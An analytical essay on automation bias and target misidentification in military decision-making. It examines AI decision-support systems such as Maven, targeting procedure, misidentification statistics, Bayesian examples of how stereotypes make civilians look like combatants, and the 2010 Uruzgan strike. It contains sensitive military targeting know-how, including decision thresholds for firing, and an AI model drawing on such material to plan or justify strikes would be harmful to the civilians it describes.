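# Automation bias and the misidentification of targets in military decisions

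## What are target misidentification and automation bias?

Target misidentification is mistaking a person or object for a lawful military target. Examples include a drone crew taking farmers for fighters and a missile battery firing on an aircraft from its own side. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants, instead of looking for information oneself. Either can occur without the other, since soldiers misidentified targets long before they had computers, and people also trust faulty machines in civilian work. The two errors occur together when someone deciding what to attack accepts a machine's wrong answer.

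Automation bias and target misidentification are now more likely to occur together because armed forces use decision-support systems, software that gathers data and offers assessments or recommendations for a person to accept or reject. The main American one is the Maven Smart System. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do the work of a targeting cell with twenty people, when a cell in the Iraq war had needed more than two thousand. They add that in the war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes, which used to take hours or days.

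### How a strike decision proceeds

No two armed forces use exactly the same targeting procedure. The Joint Targeting School (2017) teaches American officers a cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the result. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, describes a fictional strike in six different stages in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, using technology that it says advanced militaries already use. To trace how a target is identified, we only need to look at intelligence, nomination, verification, approval, attack and assessment.

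The first step is intelligence, and satellites, drones and phone intercepts produce far more of it than analysts can read. Someone has to determine, for example, whether the trucks outside a building carry rockets or flour. Part of the work is building a pattern of life, a record of a person's or place's normal activity that makes unusual activity easier to spot. In the Airwars story, software does much of this work. One algorithm scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve sites in a month. Other algorithms log each phone that enters one of those sites, a disused community centre, and translate a text message sent from there as "launching soon".

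At nomination, someone proposes a particular person or building for attack, and software may recommend targets as well as describe what it detects. The army in the story scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy and classes everyone at seven or above as a member, subject to an analyst's confirmation. The phone's owner, Christo, scores seven. The analyst has three minutes. He looks at some social media posts, a list of contacts and some camera sightings, skips the remaining evidence and confirms the classification. Later the software also classes four people loading trucks as military-age males, a label for men and older boys seen in surveillance. People often treat this label as a sign of combatant status, although it has no such meaning in law. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of AI with separate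 difficulties, and that seems right, since mistranslating a message and misclassifying a person call for different checks.

Verification should test the nomination. Intelligence staff confirm what a site is and what its occupants do, and they compare it with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. Old information is a constant problem because a building can change hands within hours. In the 2009 edition of *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, since replaced, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told commands to estimate the damage a strike might do using imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

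Then a commander, usually with a lawyer's advice, approves or refuses the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets five questions that somebody must answer before any attack. The first is whether anyone has positively identified the target. The others are which civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon, whether another weapon or method would spare them, how many civilians would become casualties if not, and whether the harm is excessive for the military advantage. In the same revision, the Joint Chiefs reworded the first question to show that identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst therefore starts from an identification that someone else supplied. If it is wrong, the analyst counts a family inside the targeted house as the enemy and expects too few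 civilian casualties. Answering the other four questions does not reveal the mistake, because those answers all depend on the first.

People can sometimes check the target once more during the attack. A drone crew may watch it until the last moment and call off the strike. When a target is about to disappear, aircrew or a forward observer may make the damage estimate themselves, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a degraded mode that creates more risk. When a missile flies to fixed coordinates, there may be nobody watching the target. Analysts later assess what the strike hit, which again requires a judgment of identity. If they wrongly count the dead as fighters, nobody learns of the misidentification.

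Several people therefore judge a target's identity in turn, but each usually starts from the previous person's description, and software increasingly writes the first description. The think tank IAPS argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software shapes the set of choices before a person considers them, and that its recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure.

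### Misidentification and harm to bystanders

A Pentagon manual defines a target as something that "performs a function for the adversary" (reported in Aftergood, 2016). Misidentification is mostly a mistake about that function. For example, an analyst can know a building's coordinates to the metre and still be wrong about who uses it.

Suppose a bomb kills a militia commander in his house and two children next door. The attacker identified the target correctly, and the children are bystanders. Now suppose the house belonged to a teacher who shares the commander's name. The damage may be the same, and the attacker may have followed every rule for sparing the neighbours, but he misidentified the target, and the person he meant to kill was a civilian. If a bomb drifts off course, the error is one of guidance. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a paper on international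 humanitarian law, also separates the decision about whether something is a military objective from the decisions about proportionality and precautions.

Official terms tend to blur this distinction. The Joint Chiefs define collateral damage as unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that would not be lawful targets, which covers both the teacher and the children. Yet a footnote to the first of their five questions says that, based on operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification. The footnote gives no figures, so it is better evidence of what practitioners believed in 2015 than of the actual rate. The Pentagon's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) says more cautiously that misidentification "can be a frequent cause" of civilian harm.

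The difference matters because the remedies differ. Planners can protect bystanders by delaying the fuse so that the bomb buries itself before it explodes, changing the direction of attack, or shifting the aimpoint. None of these measures helps the teacher, and a more accurate weapon makes his death more certain.

The standard meant to protect civilians from misidentification is positive identification (PID), which requires reasonable certainty before an attack that the target is lawful. The Joint Chiefs' glossary defines PID by its methods, such as visual recognition, electronic emissions and friend-or-foe signals, and attaches no degree of certainty to it. These methods suit tanks and aircraft, which have recognisable signatures, but a fighter in ordinary clothes may have none. The 2022 plan was evidently meant to address the lack of a defined degree of certainty, since it directs regional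 commands to publish PID policies that cover levels of certainty about both location and function, and asks the Joint Staff to standardise the words for certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object to a single fixed threshold of "certain enough" because they think it does not reflect how targeting works in practice. Reasonable certainty is best read as a requirement whose strictness depends on the situation. What the legal duty to verify a target adds to it is a separate question.

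### Automation bias and the errors near it

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases despite contradictory evidence. The bias usually takes one of two forms.

A commission error occurs when a person acts on an automated aid's wrong advice. For example, software might label a parked lorry as a rocket launcher. The analyst has a second video feed open that shows men unloading furniture from the lorry, but she accepts the label and forwards the target nomination.

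An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A planner prepares a strike on a building beside a military compound. His software compares the site with the no-strike list and raises no alert, because the database still records the building as a barracks. It is now a school. Recent images on file show a playground and a new wall between the building and the compound, but the planner takes the silence for clearance and never opens them. (Whether anything like this happened before the strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, is a separate matter.)

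Automation bias does not require AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's plainest example is the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People who had substantial evidence against the system found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

Relying on a machine can be the right choice. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are told to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier because the flight computer handles the launch better and a pilot who interferes makes a crash more likely. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following a machine's advice as much as its accuracy warrants, even when that means following it nearly always.

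Several other failings can look like automation bias to an observer. Complacency is checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. It concerns how closely someone watches the system, while automation bias concerns what they let it decide, though the two would be hard to separate in the planner's case. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even though the advice is good enough to follow. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that a person who over-trusts a system will not also be averse to it, but a person who does not over-trust it may not be averse to it either.

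Confirmation bias, which predates these machines, is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence so that it fits what one already believes. An analyst convinced that a compound houses militants may take any man standing at the gate for a guard. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* names confirmation bias as a source of misidentification, and *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists it separately from automation bias among the human limits that matter for military AI. The two biases can occur in sequence, when an analyst accepts a machine's label and then looks for evidence to support it. An investigator who finds only the second step may blame the analyst's preconceptions without discovering that they came from the machine.

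Machine error is different from automation bias. Software that mistakes a lorry for a launcher has made an error, however people respond to it. Automation bias lies in how a person uses the output, so a wrong output that the user could not check is not by itself automation bias. In the Airwars story, the analyst can see the original text message but does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. If the translation is wrong, he has not neglected evidence he could have checked. He could still have marked the translation as unconfirmed, and treating it as certain would be his own error. The three-minute limit is harder to classify. An analyst who skips evidence for lack of time may not particularly trust the machine, and the fault then lies largely with whoever decided that three minutes was enough. That decision could itself rest on automation bias. *Practical Judgment, Virtue,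 and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* raises the possibility that such bias affects how people judge the risks of handing over a targeting process.

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Silence from a system meant to raise alerts also counts as advice here, since it implies there is nothing to worry about.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
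|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct reliance | Wrongful rejection; may reflect algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Wrongful acceptance, by commission or omission; may reflect automation bias | Correct rejection: the human check works |

A single bad strike in the bottom-left cell does not establish automation bias. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the user can do no better alone, following it every time is sensible, and five cases in 100 will still land in that cell. To establish bias, one needs to know what else the person could have seen and how accurate the system was or, in an experiment, what people decide without the aid or with the same advice from a human.

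### False positives and false negatives

The table sorts outcomes by whether the advice was right, but not by the direction of a wrong judgment. A false positive is a civilian or friend judged to be an enemy, and a false negative is an enemy judged harmless. The terms are easy to confuse, as the example of the planner's school shows. Software that screens for protected sites produces a false negative when it misses the school, and the attacker who relies on it then commits a false positive by treating the school as a military target.

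With the same evidence, reducing the number of civilians wrongly flagged increases the number of fighters missed, and vice versa. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 50 are fighters. The base rate, meaning the share of combatants among all the people who might be observed, is 5 per cent. A scoring system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians, which gives 45 fighters and 95 civilians. About two-thirds of the people flagged are civilians, although "90 per cent accurate" would be a fair description of the system. If its operators raise the cut-off so that it flags only 70 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the civilians, it flags 35 fighters and 19 civilians, but misses 15 fighters instead of 5. Only better evidence can reduce both errors at once. Choosing a cut-off, such as the seven used to condemn Christo, therefore means deciding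 how many wrongly flagged civilians to accept in exchange for how many fighters found.

A soldier at a checkpoint makes the same choice in a second or two. Let *p* be his estimate of the probability that the approaching driver is an attacker. If he weighs the harm of letting an attacker through as *M* and the harm of shooting a civilian as *C*, then firing looks like the smaller expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *M*). If he weighs the two harms equally, he fires when *p* is above 50 per cent. If he counts a missed attack as nine times worse, he fires above 10 per cent, and at that level nine of every ten drivers he shoots may be innocent. Fear of attack raises *M*, because a missed attack would kill him and his friends, while the other mistake would kill a stranger. Fear may also raise *p*, by making an ambiguous movement look hostile. Training in what hostile behaviour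 looks like might correct *p* but would do little about *M*.

This is a model of the pressure, not a measurement of what frightened soldiers do. But armed forces accept the trade-off in principle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe collateral damage estimation as a balance between risks to the mission, forces and civilians, in which each added restriction on a weapon can raise the danger to friendly troops. They also state that the method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. An analyst in a distant headquarters is not in personal danger but may feel similar pressure on behalf of troops in the field, and a message that reads "launching soon" is enough to cause it.

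## How often do armed forces mistake civilians or their own side for the enemy?

Investigators have counted many cases in which soldiers attacked civilians or comrades whom they took for the enemy, but they could count only the cases that somebody discovered, and they rarely counted correct identifications. In a 2018 report for the research organisation CNA, Larry Lewis, lead analyst on the US military's 2010 study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, found that misidentification was behind about half of all the civilian casualties that US forces caused there. According to Lewis, troops aimed at civilians they had mistaken for the enemy just as often as they harmed civilians who were near a real target.

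In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain outpost in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four, all between 6 and 17 years old. They had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. A year earlier, after a bomb and gunfire had hit an Afghan army vehicle, American snipers saw a man in a ditch holding something that looked like a weapon. They shot the man, a local farmer, when he climbed out still holding it.

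Soldiers also attack their own side. Lewis reports that in the major combat of 2003 in Iraq, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17 per cent. A Patriot missile battery shot down one of the 19, a Navy pilot. At Nasiriyah, a Marine company in a firefight called for air support without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge ahead of it, and the aircraft killed at least ten Marines. Near Basra, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a recognition panel. Their controller told them no friendly forces were close, so they decided the orange objects were the rockets they had been expecting to find. They attacked the convoy and killed a British soldier.

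The 17 per cent figure could easily have been different. If the 19 are deaths, as the small total suggests, about half of them occurred at Nasiriyah alone. The percentage also depends on how many casualties the Iraqis inflicted. If they had inflicted ten times as many, the same 19 would have been about 2 per cent of the total.

### How analysts made the Afghan counts

Lewis's estimate of a half is of little use for the early years of the war in Afghanistan. In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper for the Joint Staff, he dates the first reliable numbers to 2009, the eighth year of the war. General Tommy Franks, who led the invasion, said "we don't do body counts". According to Type Investigations' *America's Afghan Victims* (2013), the US-led coalition began to track civilian casualties only in 2008, and did so very incompletely.

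The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) describes the reporting system. Units reported incidents to a coalition headquarters, where a tracking cell with a handful of staff compiled the reports but could not confirm them. In February 2010 the coalition's commander was still asking whether particular units caused more incidents than others, and nobody could tell him. The study uses "casualties" to mean local civilians wounded or killed.

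For some questions, the analysts read individual reports of 43 incidents from early 2010 in which troops had moved from warnings towards force, typically against a driver or pedestrian who came too close. In only four cases had the person or group shown clear hostile intent at the outset. In the other 39, the troops were still trying to work out whom they were facing, and 34 of those cases ended with civilian casualties. The analysts had chosen 36 of the 43 cases because civilians were hurt in them, so the 34 out of 39 does not show how dangerous an ordinary checkpoint encounter was.

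Lewis gives no method or footnote for the figure of "about half". In the 2013 paper he had called misidentification the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and cited the 2010 study, but censors removed most of the numbers from the public version of its statistics chapter. The Joint Chiefs' 2015 footnote also attributes most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, though it may well rest on the same analysis. Shortland, Sari and Nader (2017), in *Recounting the Dead*, complained that apart from annual reports there had been little data-driven work on the civilians the coalition killed. Lewis's figure is best treated as a well-placed analyst's summary of data that outsiders cannot check. It is good evidence that the problem was large, but only weak evidence that the share was 50 per cent rather than 35 or 65.

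### The Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria

US military records give a much lower share. Through information requests and lawsuits, the *New York Times* obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) reports that, by the military's own account, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of cases, which would be about nine of the 216.

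The newspaper's reporters also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. Misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of these incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

Some attackers mistook rescuers hurrying towards a freshly bombed building for fighters. Others saw men on motorcycles riding "in formation" and wrongly inferred that an attack was coming. In another case, a "heavy object" that a man dragged into a building was a child. In an interview on WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths*, the host read out further cases from Khan's article, including that of an elderly woman whom the military had mistaken for a man associated with the Islamic State (ISIS).

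Khan thinks confirmation bias explains many of these errors better than confusion does. In November 2016 a task force received a report of an explosives factory in a village north of Raqqa. The task force's operators saw white bags in a walled compound and took them for ammonium nitrate. When they hit a truck that had left the compound, they saw flashes and thought explosives were going off. They therefore got approval to bomb three buildings. A later military review found no ammonium nitrate. The flashes were reflections from a nearby building, and the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

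Among the sites the reporters visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned far in advance as in hurried ones, so haste cannot fully explain it either.

### Why the shares differ

The figures of half, 17 per cent and 4 per cent measure different things. The Afghan figure includes shootings at checkpoints and on patrol, where a nervous soldier has to judge a stranger's intentions, while the Iraq and Syria files cover only air strikes. Misidentification probably accounts for a smaller share of the harm from air strikes, because a large bomb can kill many people near its target.

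Part of the gap, however, comes from whether anyone on the ground could correct the mistake. In Kunar, the district police told the American unit within an hour that it had hit civilians. The Afghan police with the snipers recognised the farmer. In Iraq and Syria the Americans had few troops on the ground, and Khan found that investigators visited the site in one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They relied mostly on video, often seconds or minutes long. In a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs, Lewis and a colleague had warned that, with so few troops on the ground, military reports should be expected to undercount misidentification systematically.

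A strike in Mosul in January 2017 shows how a misidentification can go uncounted. The strike hit three homes and killed 16 civilians. The military believed it had hit a headquarters for foreign fighters, while three ISIS buildings down the street were untouched. Reviewers looked at 82 seconds of footage, saw no dead civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the *Times*. Until then, the case could not have been counted as credible, so it could not have added to the 4 per cent.

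Other cases go uncounted because the attackers record the dead civilians as fighters. In July 2016, American forces bombed three "staging areas" at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters killed. American investigators later conceded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among the fighters. Khan's team collected the names of the dead and concluded that more than 120 villagers had died. Survivors told the team that ISIS had not been near the houses. The strike could be classed as a misidentification or as a successful attack that also killed some bystanders, depending on who the dead were.

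Khan discusses Tokhar as a failure to detect civilians rather than as a misidentification. She attributes nearly three-quarters of the casualties at the visited sites to such failures, and her categories plainly overlap. If the attackers saw the villagers and thought they were fighters, they misidentified them in the sense used here, and her figure of "nearly a third" for misidentification is too low.

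The share of harm attributed to misidentification also depends on whether one counts incidents or people. In more than half of the cases that the military accepted, someone walked or drove into the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft. These cases usually killed one or two people each and made up only 10 per cent of the acknowledged casualties. Counting incidents therefore gives little weight to the rarer strikes that destroy a house full of people, which is partly why misidentification accounts for a larger share when one counts victims.

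The reporters' figures also have weaknesses. The sites were not a random sample, and the team could find both the exact point of impact and people who had been there in only 35 of the credible cases. The 17 per cent represents between six and sixteen incidents, depending on which sites it covers. But the reporters checked death certificates and hospital records, which the military almost never did, and most of the known errors in the official files are in the same direction. Duck of Minerva (2014), a political science blog, describes an earlier report in which Lewis attributed the gap between low official counts and higher outside ones to institutional culture and methods of estimation. The 4 per cent is almost certainly too low, but the true share for that air war is unknown.

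### The missing denominator

Suppose US forces attack *W* civilians whom they mistake for enemies, harm *B* civilians as bystanders, and attack *R* people whom they correctly identify as enemies. Lewis's figure of one half is *W* / (*W* + *B*), the proportion of harmed civilians who were mistaken for enemies. A commander would want to know the error rate, *W* / (*W* + *R*), which is the proportion of people attacked as enemies who were in fact civilians. If *W* and *B* are both 50, Lewis's figure is one half whatever *R* is, but the error rate is 50 per cent if *R* is 50 and 1 per cent if *R* is 4,950.

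Misidentification's share of the harm can rise even when total harm falls. If smaller bombs cut *B* from 50 to 25 and nothing else changes, misidentification goes from half of the harm to two-thirds. Something like this may have happened, since Lewis wrote in 2013 that the United States had put considerable effort into reducing collateral damage and had given less attention to misidentification.

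An Afghan villager would want to know a different rate, the share of civilians watched by soldiers whom the soldiers end up attacking. Calculating it requires a count of the civilians they rightly left alone. The 2010 study found that official rules commonly required troops to report only bad news, and its team learned from conversations with troops about soldiers who had held their fire. When good decisions are recorded, it is often because something went wrong afterwards. For example, in March 2017, operators in Mosul twice called off a strike on a mortar because civilians had come into view, and we know about those decisions because the third attempt killed a man pushing a cart.

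A few casualty counts come with an incomplete count of the encounters in which mistakes could have occurred. In the first half of 2005, US forces in Iraq reported 1,524 incidents in which they escalated force, mostly at checkpoints and around convoys. These incidents killed 139 civilians and wounded 488, or roughly one death for every eleven incidents. The incident count excludes drivers who stopped when told to, and the figures don't show how many of the others were attackers.

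Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 air strikes in one part of northern Iraq. According to GIJN's *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, they concluded that one strike in five killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. That figure includes strikes that killed bystanders as well as those that mistook civilians for the enemy. The later visits covered a different sample, so I would not rest any argument on multiplying the one in five by their 17 per cent, which would imply that about three strikes in a hundred involved a serious misidentification.

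### Does a person at the trigger protect civilians?

In a 2018 report written for a debate about autonomous weapons, Lewis notes that American soldiers in Afghanistan several times killed people who seemed to threaten them but turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. He was responding to an observer at a 2017 meeting who worried that a machine would not notice that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. Lewis infers that having a person make the final decision to fire does not by itself protect civilians, contrary to what many diplomats discussing these weapons at the United Nations believed. He also infers that human judgment often does more good earlier, in planning and intelligence.

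The inference is right that a human decision does not remove the risk, and a few dead farmers are enough to show this, whatever the total number of attacks. But the cases do not show that the person at the trigger makes little difference. Lewis picked incidents in which somebody fired at the wrong people, which leaves out occasions when somebody looked again and held fire, as in the two aborted attempts in Mosul. Even in one of Lewis's own cases, an attack on a convoy in Uruzgan, the helicopter crews stopped shooting when they noticed brightly coloured clothes. The cases also include no attacks by weapons that chose their own targets, so they do not show whether such a weapon would have done better or worse.

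A comparison of aircraft gives the second part better support. Lewis studied military data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found, as Common Dreams (2013) reported, that drone strikes were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by manned aircraft. A person decided to fire in both cases, so having a human make that decision cannot explain the difference. Lewis blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. He also says units trusted the drones' cameras and precise weapons so much that they adopted inadequate targeting procedures. He cautions that the result is specific to that period and setting. Drones may have had harder missions, and the count does not separate civilians mistaken for the enemy from bystanders.

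Lewis asks states to compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. This is the right test, provided the missions are comparable. To run it, armed forces would have to record mistaken attacks, attacks that hit a real enemy, and times when somebody decided not to fire.

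## How do expectations about civilian behaviour make civilians look like combatants?

Soldiers watching a stranger seldom have proof of who he is, so they compare his behaviour with how they think a civilian would act. They may expect civilians in a war to flee the fighting or stay indoors, to travel by day with women and children, and to stop when a soldier warns them. A man who does something else stands out. Soldiers then have to interpret his behaviour, and they can mistake it for a threat because it surprised them.

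American troops in Afghanistan did not always wait or try another tactic when they could have. A 2010 Department of Defense study found that this contributed to civilian casualties, especially when troops "ascribed hostile intent to civilians who were acting in unexpected ways". Censors removed most of the pages on hostile intent, so the public version does not show how often troops made this mistake.

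Civilians have many ordinary reasons to behave unexpectedly. They have to work even near a battlefield, like the girls who were cutting grass in Kunar. They run towards a bombed building because relatives are inside, and they stop at the roadside to pray. Fear makes some people run from soldiers and others freeze, and it may lead a family to travel at night. Interviews for the 2010 study suggested that after a killing several provinces away, farmers worried that troops would shoot them in their own fields. A farmer with that worry might hide when a patrol appears, which could make the patrol suspicious and lead to another mistaken shooting.

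According to the study, soldiers at checkpoints escalate force step by step partly to test whether someone has hostile intent. They judge this by whether he complies, which only works if he understands what they want. A driver may miss a hand signal in the glare, or mistake a warning shot for an ambush and accelerate. The soldier then mistakes the failed signal for evidence of hostile intent.

The same behaviour often has several possible explanations. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his experience as a Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan to point out that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. An observer who expects an attack will find the bomb the most natural explanation, and is then likely to interpret whatever the child does next on that assumption.

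### How a false expectation changes the odds

Suppose 1,000 men live near a road and 20 of them are fighters. One night, half the fighters dig beside the road to plant bombs. Five per cent of the 980 civilians also dig there, to clear irrigation ditches. That makes 10 fighters and 49 civilians with shovels. If a drone crew picks out one of these 59 men at random, the probability that he is a fighter is 10/59, or about 17 per cent.

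If the crew believed that only 0.5 per cent of civilians ever dig at night, they would expect about five civilian diggers instead of 49, and they would put the probability that the same man is a fighter at 10/14.9, or 67 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the general form of the calculation. Let F stand for "fighter", C for "civilian" and D for "digs at night":

*P*(F | D) = *P*(D | F) × *P*(F) / [*P*(D | F) × *P*(F) + *P*(D | C) × *P*(C)]

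With the true figures, the probability that the person is a combatant is 0.5 × 0.02 / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or 0.17. The stereotype distorts *P*(D | C), the probability that a civilian would do what the observer has just seen. A crew can make this error even if it knows exactly how many fighters there are and how they plant bombs. Thorough training in enemy tactics could therefore leave the error uncorrected, because it doesn't teach crews how farmers behave. A well-built pattern of life is an attempt to measure *P*(D | C) for one place.

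Whether the false expectation leads to a death depends on how sure the crew want to be that someone is a combatant before they fire. If they fire only above 50 per cent, they would shoot the digger because of the stereotype and hold fire without it. If fear of an attack has lowered their threshold to 10 per cent, they would still shoot at 17 per cent, so correcting their beliefs about farmers would not prevent the death.

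Evidence can also mislead when an observer counts it twice. Digging is ten times as common among the fighters as among the civilians, so seeing a man dig raises the odds that he is a fighter from 1:49 to 10:49, or about 17 per cent. If the crew then treat the long tool he is holding as a second tenfold sign, they raise the odds to 100:49, or 67 per cent. But everyone who digs holds a tool, so the odds should stay at 10:49.

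Something similar may have happened to Ramos in August 2009. His platoon had radio intercepts indicating that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two of their own side. The three sources agreed, but if the snipers took the movement for the enemy because of the intercepts, that agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

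### Sex, age and dress

The label "military-age male" sounds like a military category, but it combines only two weak signs that someone is a fighter, sex and age. If the invented example also included 1,000 women, none of them fighters, learning that someone is a man would raise the probability that he is a fighter from 1 per cent to 2. His sex is evidence, but far too weak to justify an attack.

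In *Compliance Trap*, a report for the campaign group Article 36, Holder (2022) notes that the label did not appear in the American rules of engagement for Afghanistan, although troops seem to have used it to help identify targets. He cites an intelligence source who told *The Intercept* that the military recorded a dead man of military age as an enemy killed in action unless something proved otherwise. This is one anonymous person's account, and it concerns how the military labelled the dead, not how crews chose whom to attack. If it is accurate, the practice would help to preserve the stereotype, because farmers killed while digging would be recorded as fighters and the military would not learn from their deaths that farmers also dig.

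Troops also have to infer people's sex and age, and they often rely on ideas about local custom to do so. In Kunar, soldiers mistook bareheaded girls for men because of a broadly correct idea that Afghan women wear headscarves. Coalition troops told the Department of Defense team that working with Afghan forces made them more aware of cultural cues that helped them recognise real threats. The rate of civilian casualties also appeared lower in joint operations in the team's data, though those operations may have been safer for other reasons.

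### Uruzgan, February 2010

At about three in the morning on 21 February 2010, an American Special Forces team landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, with 30 Afghan soldiers and police. They were looking for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio messages called on Taliban fighters to gather and attack the team. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship spotted three vehicles driving south.

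The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians. According to Holder, whose account draws on the military's transcripts, they were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. They were travelling to Kandahar through what they knew was Taliban territory, together and in the dark because they thought it safer.

At 4:55, a minute after the gunship's crew reported that they were tracking the vehicles, the team's air controller said "those vehicles are bad", but added that they would have to work on getting enough to attack. Only the vehicles' presence in the area connected them to the radio messages. The controller first planned to have the gunship fire in front of the vehicles to hold them back. When the gunship's crew suggested that a Predator drone take a look, he put the plan on hold, hoping that a clear sight of weapons would allow him to destroy the vehicles. The gunship could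 not stay in any case. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Geographical Imaginations' timed reconstruction of the strike, the gunship's commander warns at 5:31 that he is almost out of fuel.

From then on, the controller relied on what the Predator's crew saw on video at an air base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida examined the same video. At first the crew could see no weapons. When they noticed a cold patch on one man's chest, the pilot said the men had taken to wrapping weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. Holder points out that the crew never considered that the men might be unarmed, and treated the lack of visible weapons as a sign of concealment. This inference is unsound because, if seeing a rifle would make an observer more confident that a man is a fighter, looking hard and finding no rifle must make the observer at least slightly less confident.

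The crew interpreted other events in the same way. After a scuffle beside one vehicle, they reported the "potential use of human shields". They called the vehicles a convoy and described the drive west, away from the village, as flanking. When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took this as confirmation that they were the enemy force, saying "that's what they do". Prayer is as common among civilians in Uruzgan as among fighters, so it should not have changed his estimate of the odds that the passengers were fighters.

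At 5:37 the analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle. The sensor operator swore and said "I don't think they have kids out at this hour". He trusted his own idea of what Afghan families do before dawn over the people whose job was to interpret the video. The pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than a rifle. But at about 6:30 the crew and the analysts both thought they saw two weapons, and they later reported a third. Searches after the strike found no weapons, so the analysts had made some of the same mistakes as the crew.

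Two hours after the first report of a child, the pilot told the controller that the analysts were counting 21 military-age males, no women and two "possible children". The analysts' original report had not included the word "possible". The controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about twelve, and within two minutes everyone had settled on "adolescents". The controller said that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

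At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed the vehicles. Lewis's report for CNA puts the vehicles 12 kilometres from the American troops by then, and Holder puts them 21 kilometres from Khod. Women came into view within six minutes and children within 25. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured. Holder says military investigators identified only 15 or 16 of the dead, and that the 23 names came from village elders.

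Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the Predator crew for reporting inaccurately and for ignoring or downplaying information that the vehicles were anything other than an attacking force. He also found that poorly functioning command posts had failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat. The ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or which way they were heading. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, but he criticised how crews used the term "positive identification". They spoke of having or not having it for weapons, when the rules applied it to the target as a whole.

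McHale also concluded that the analysts' assessments could have prevented the strike if the crew had passed them on. This is probably true of the first report, at 5:37. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* likewise notes that, according to the report, two children were in sight before the strike. Lewis goes further, saying the ground forces were unaware that the analysts had told the crew about children. The transcript contradicts him, since the controller did hear about the children, although in a diluted form, and asked whether they were old enough to fight. Better communication might therefore not have been enough, because the team had already found a way to see children as possible combatants.

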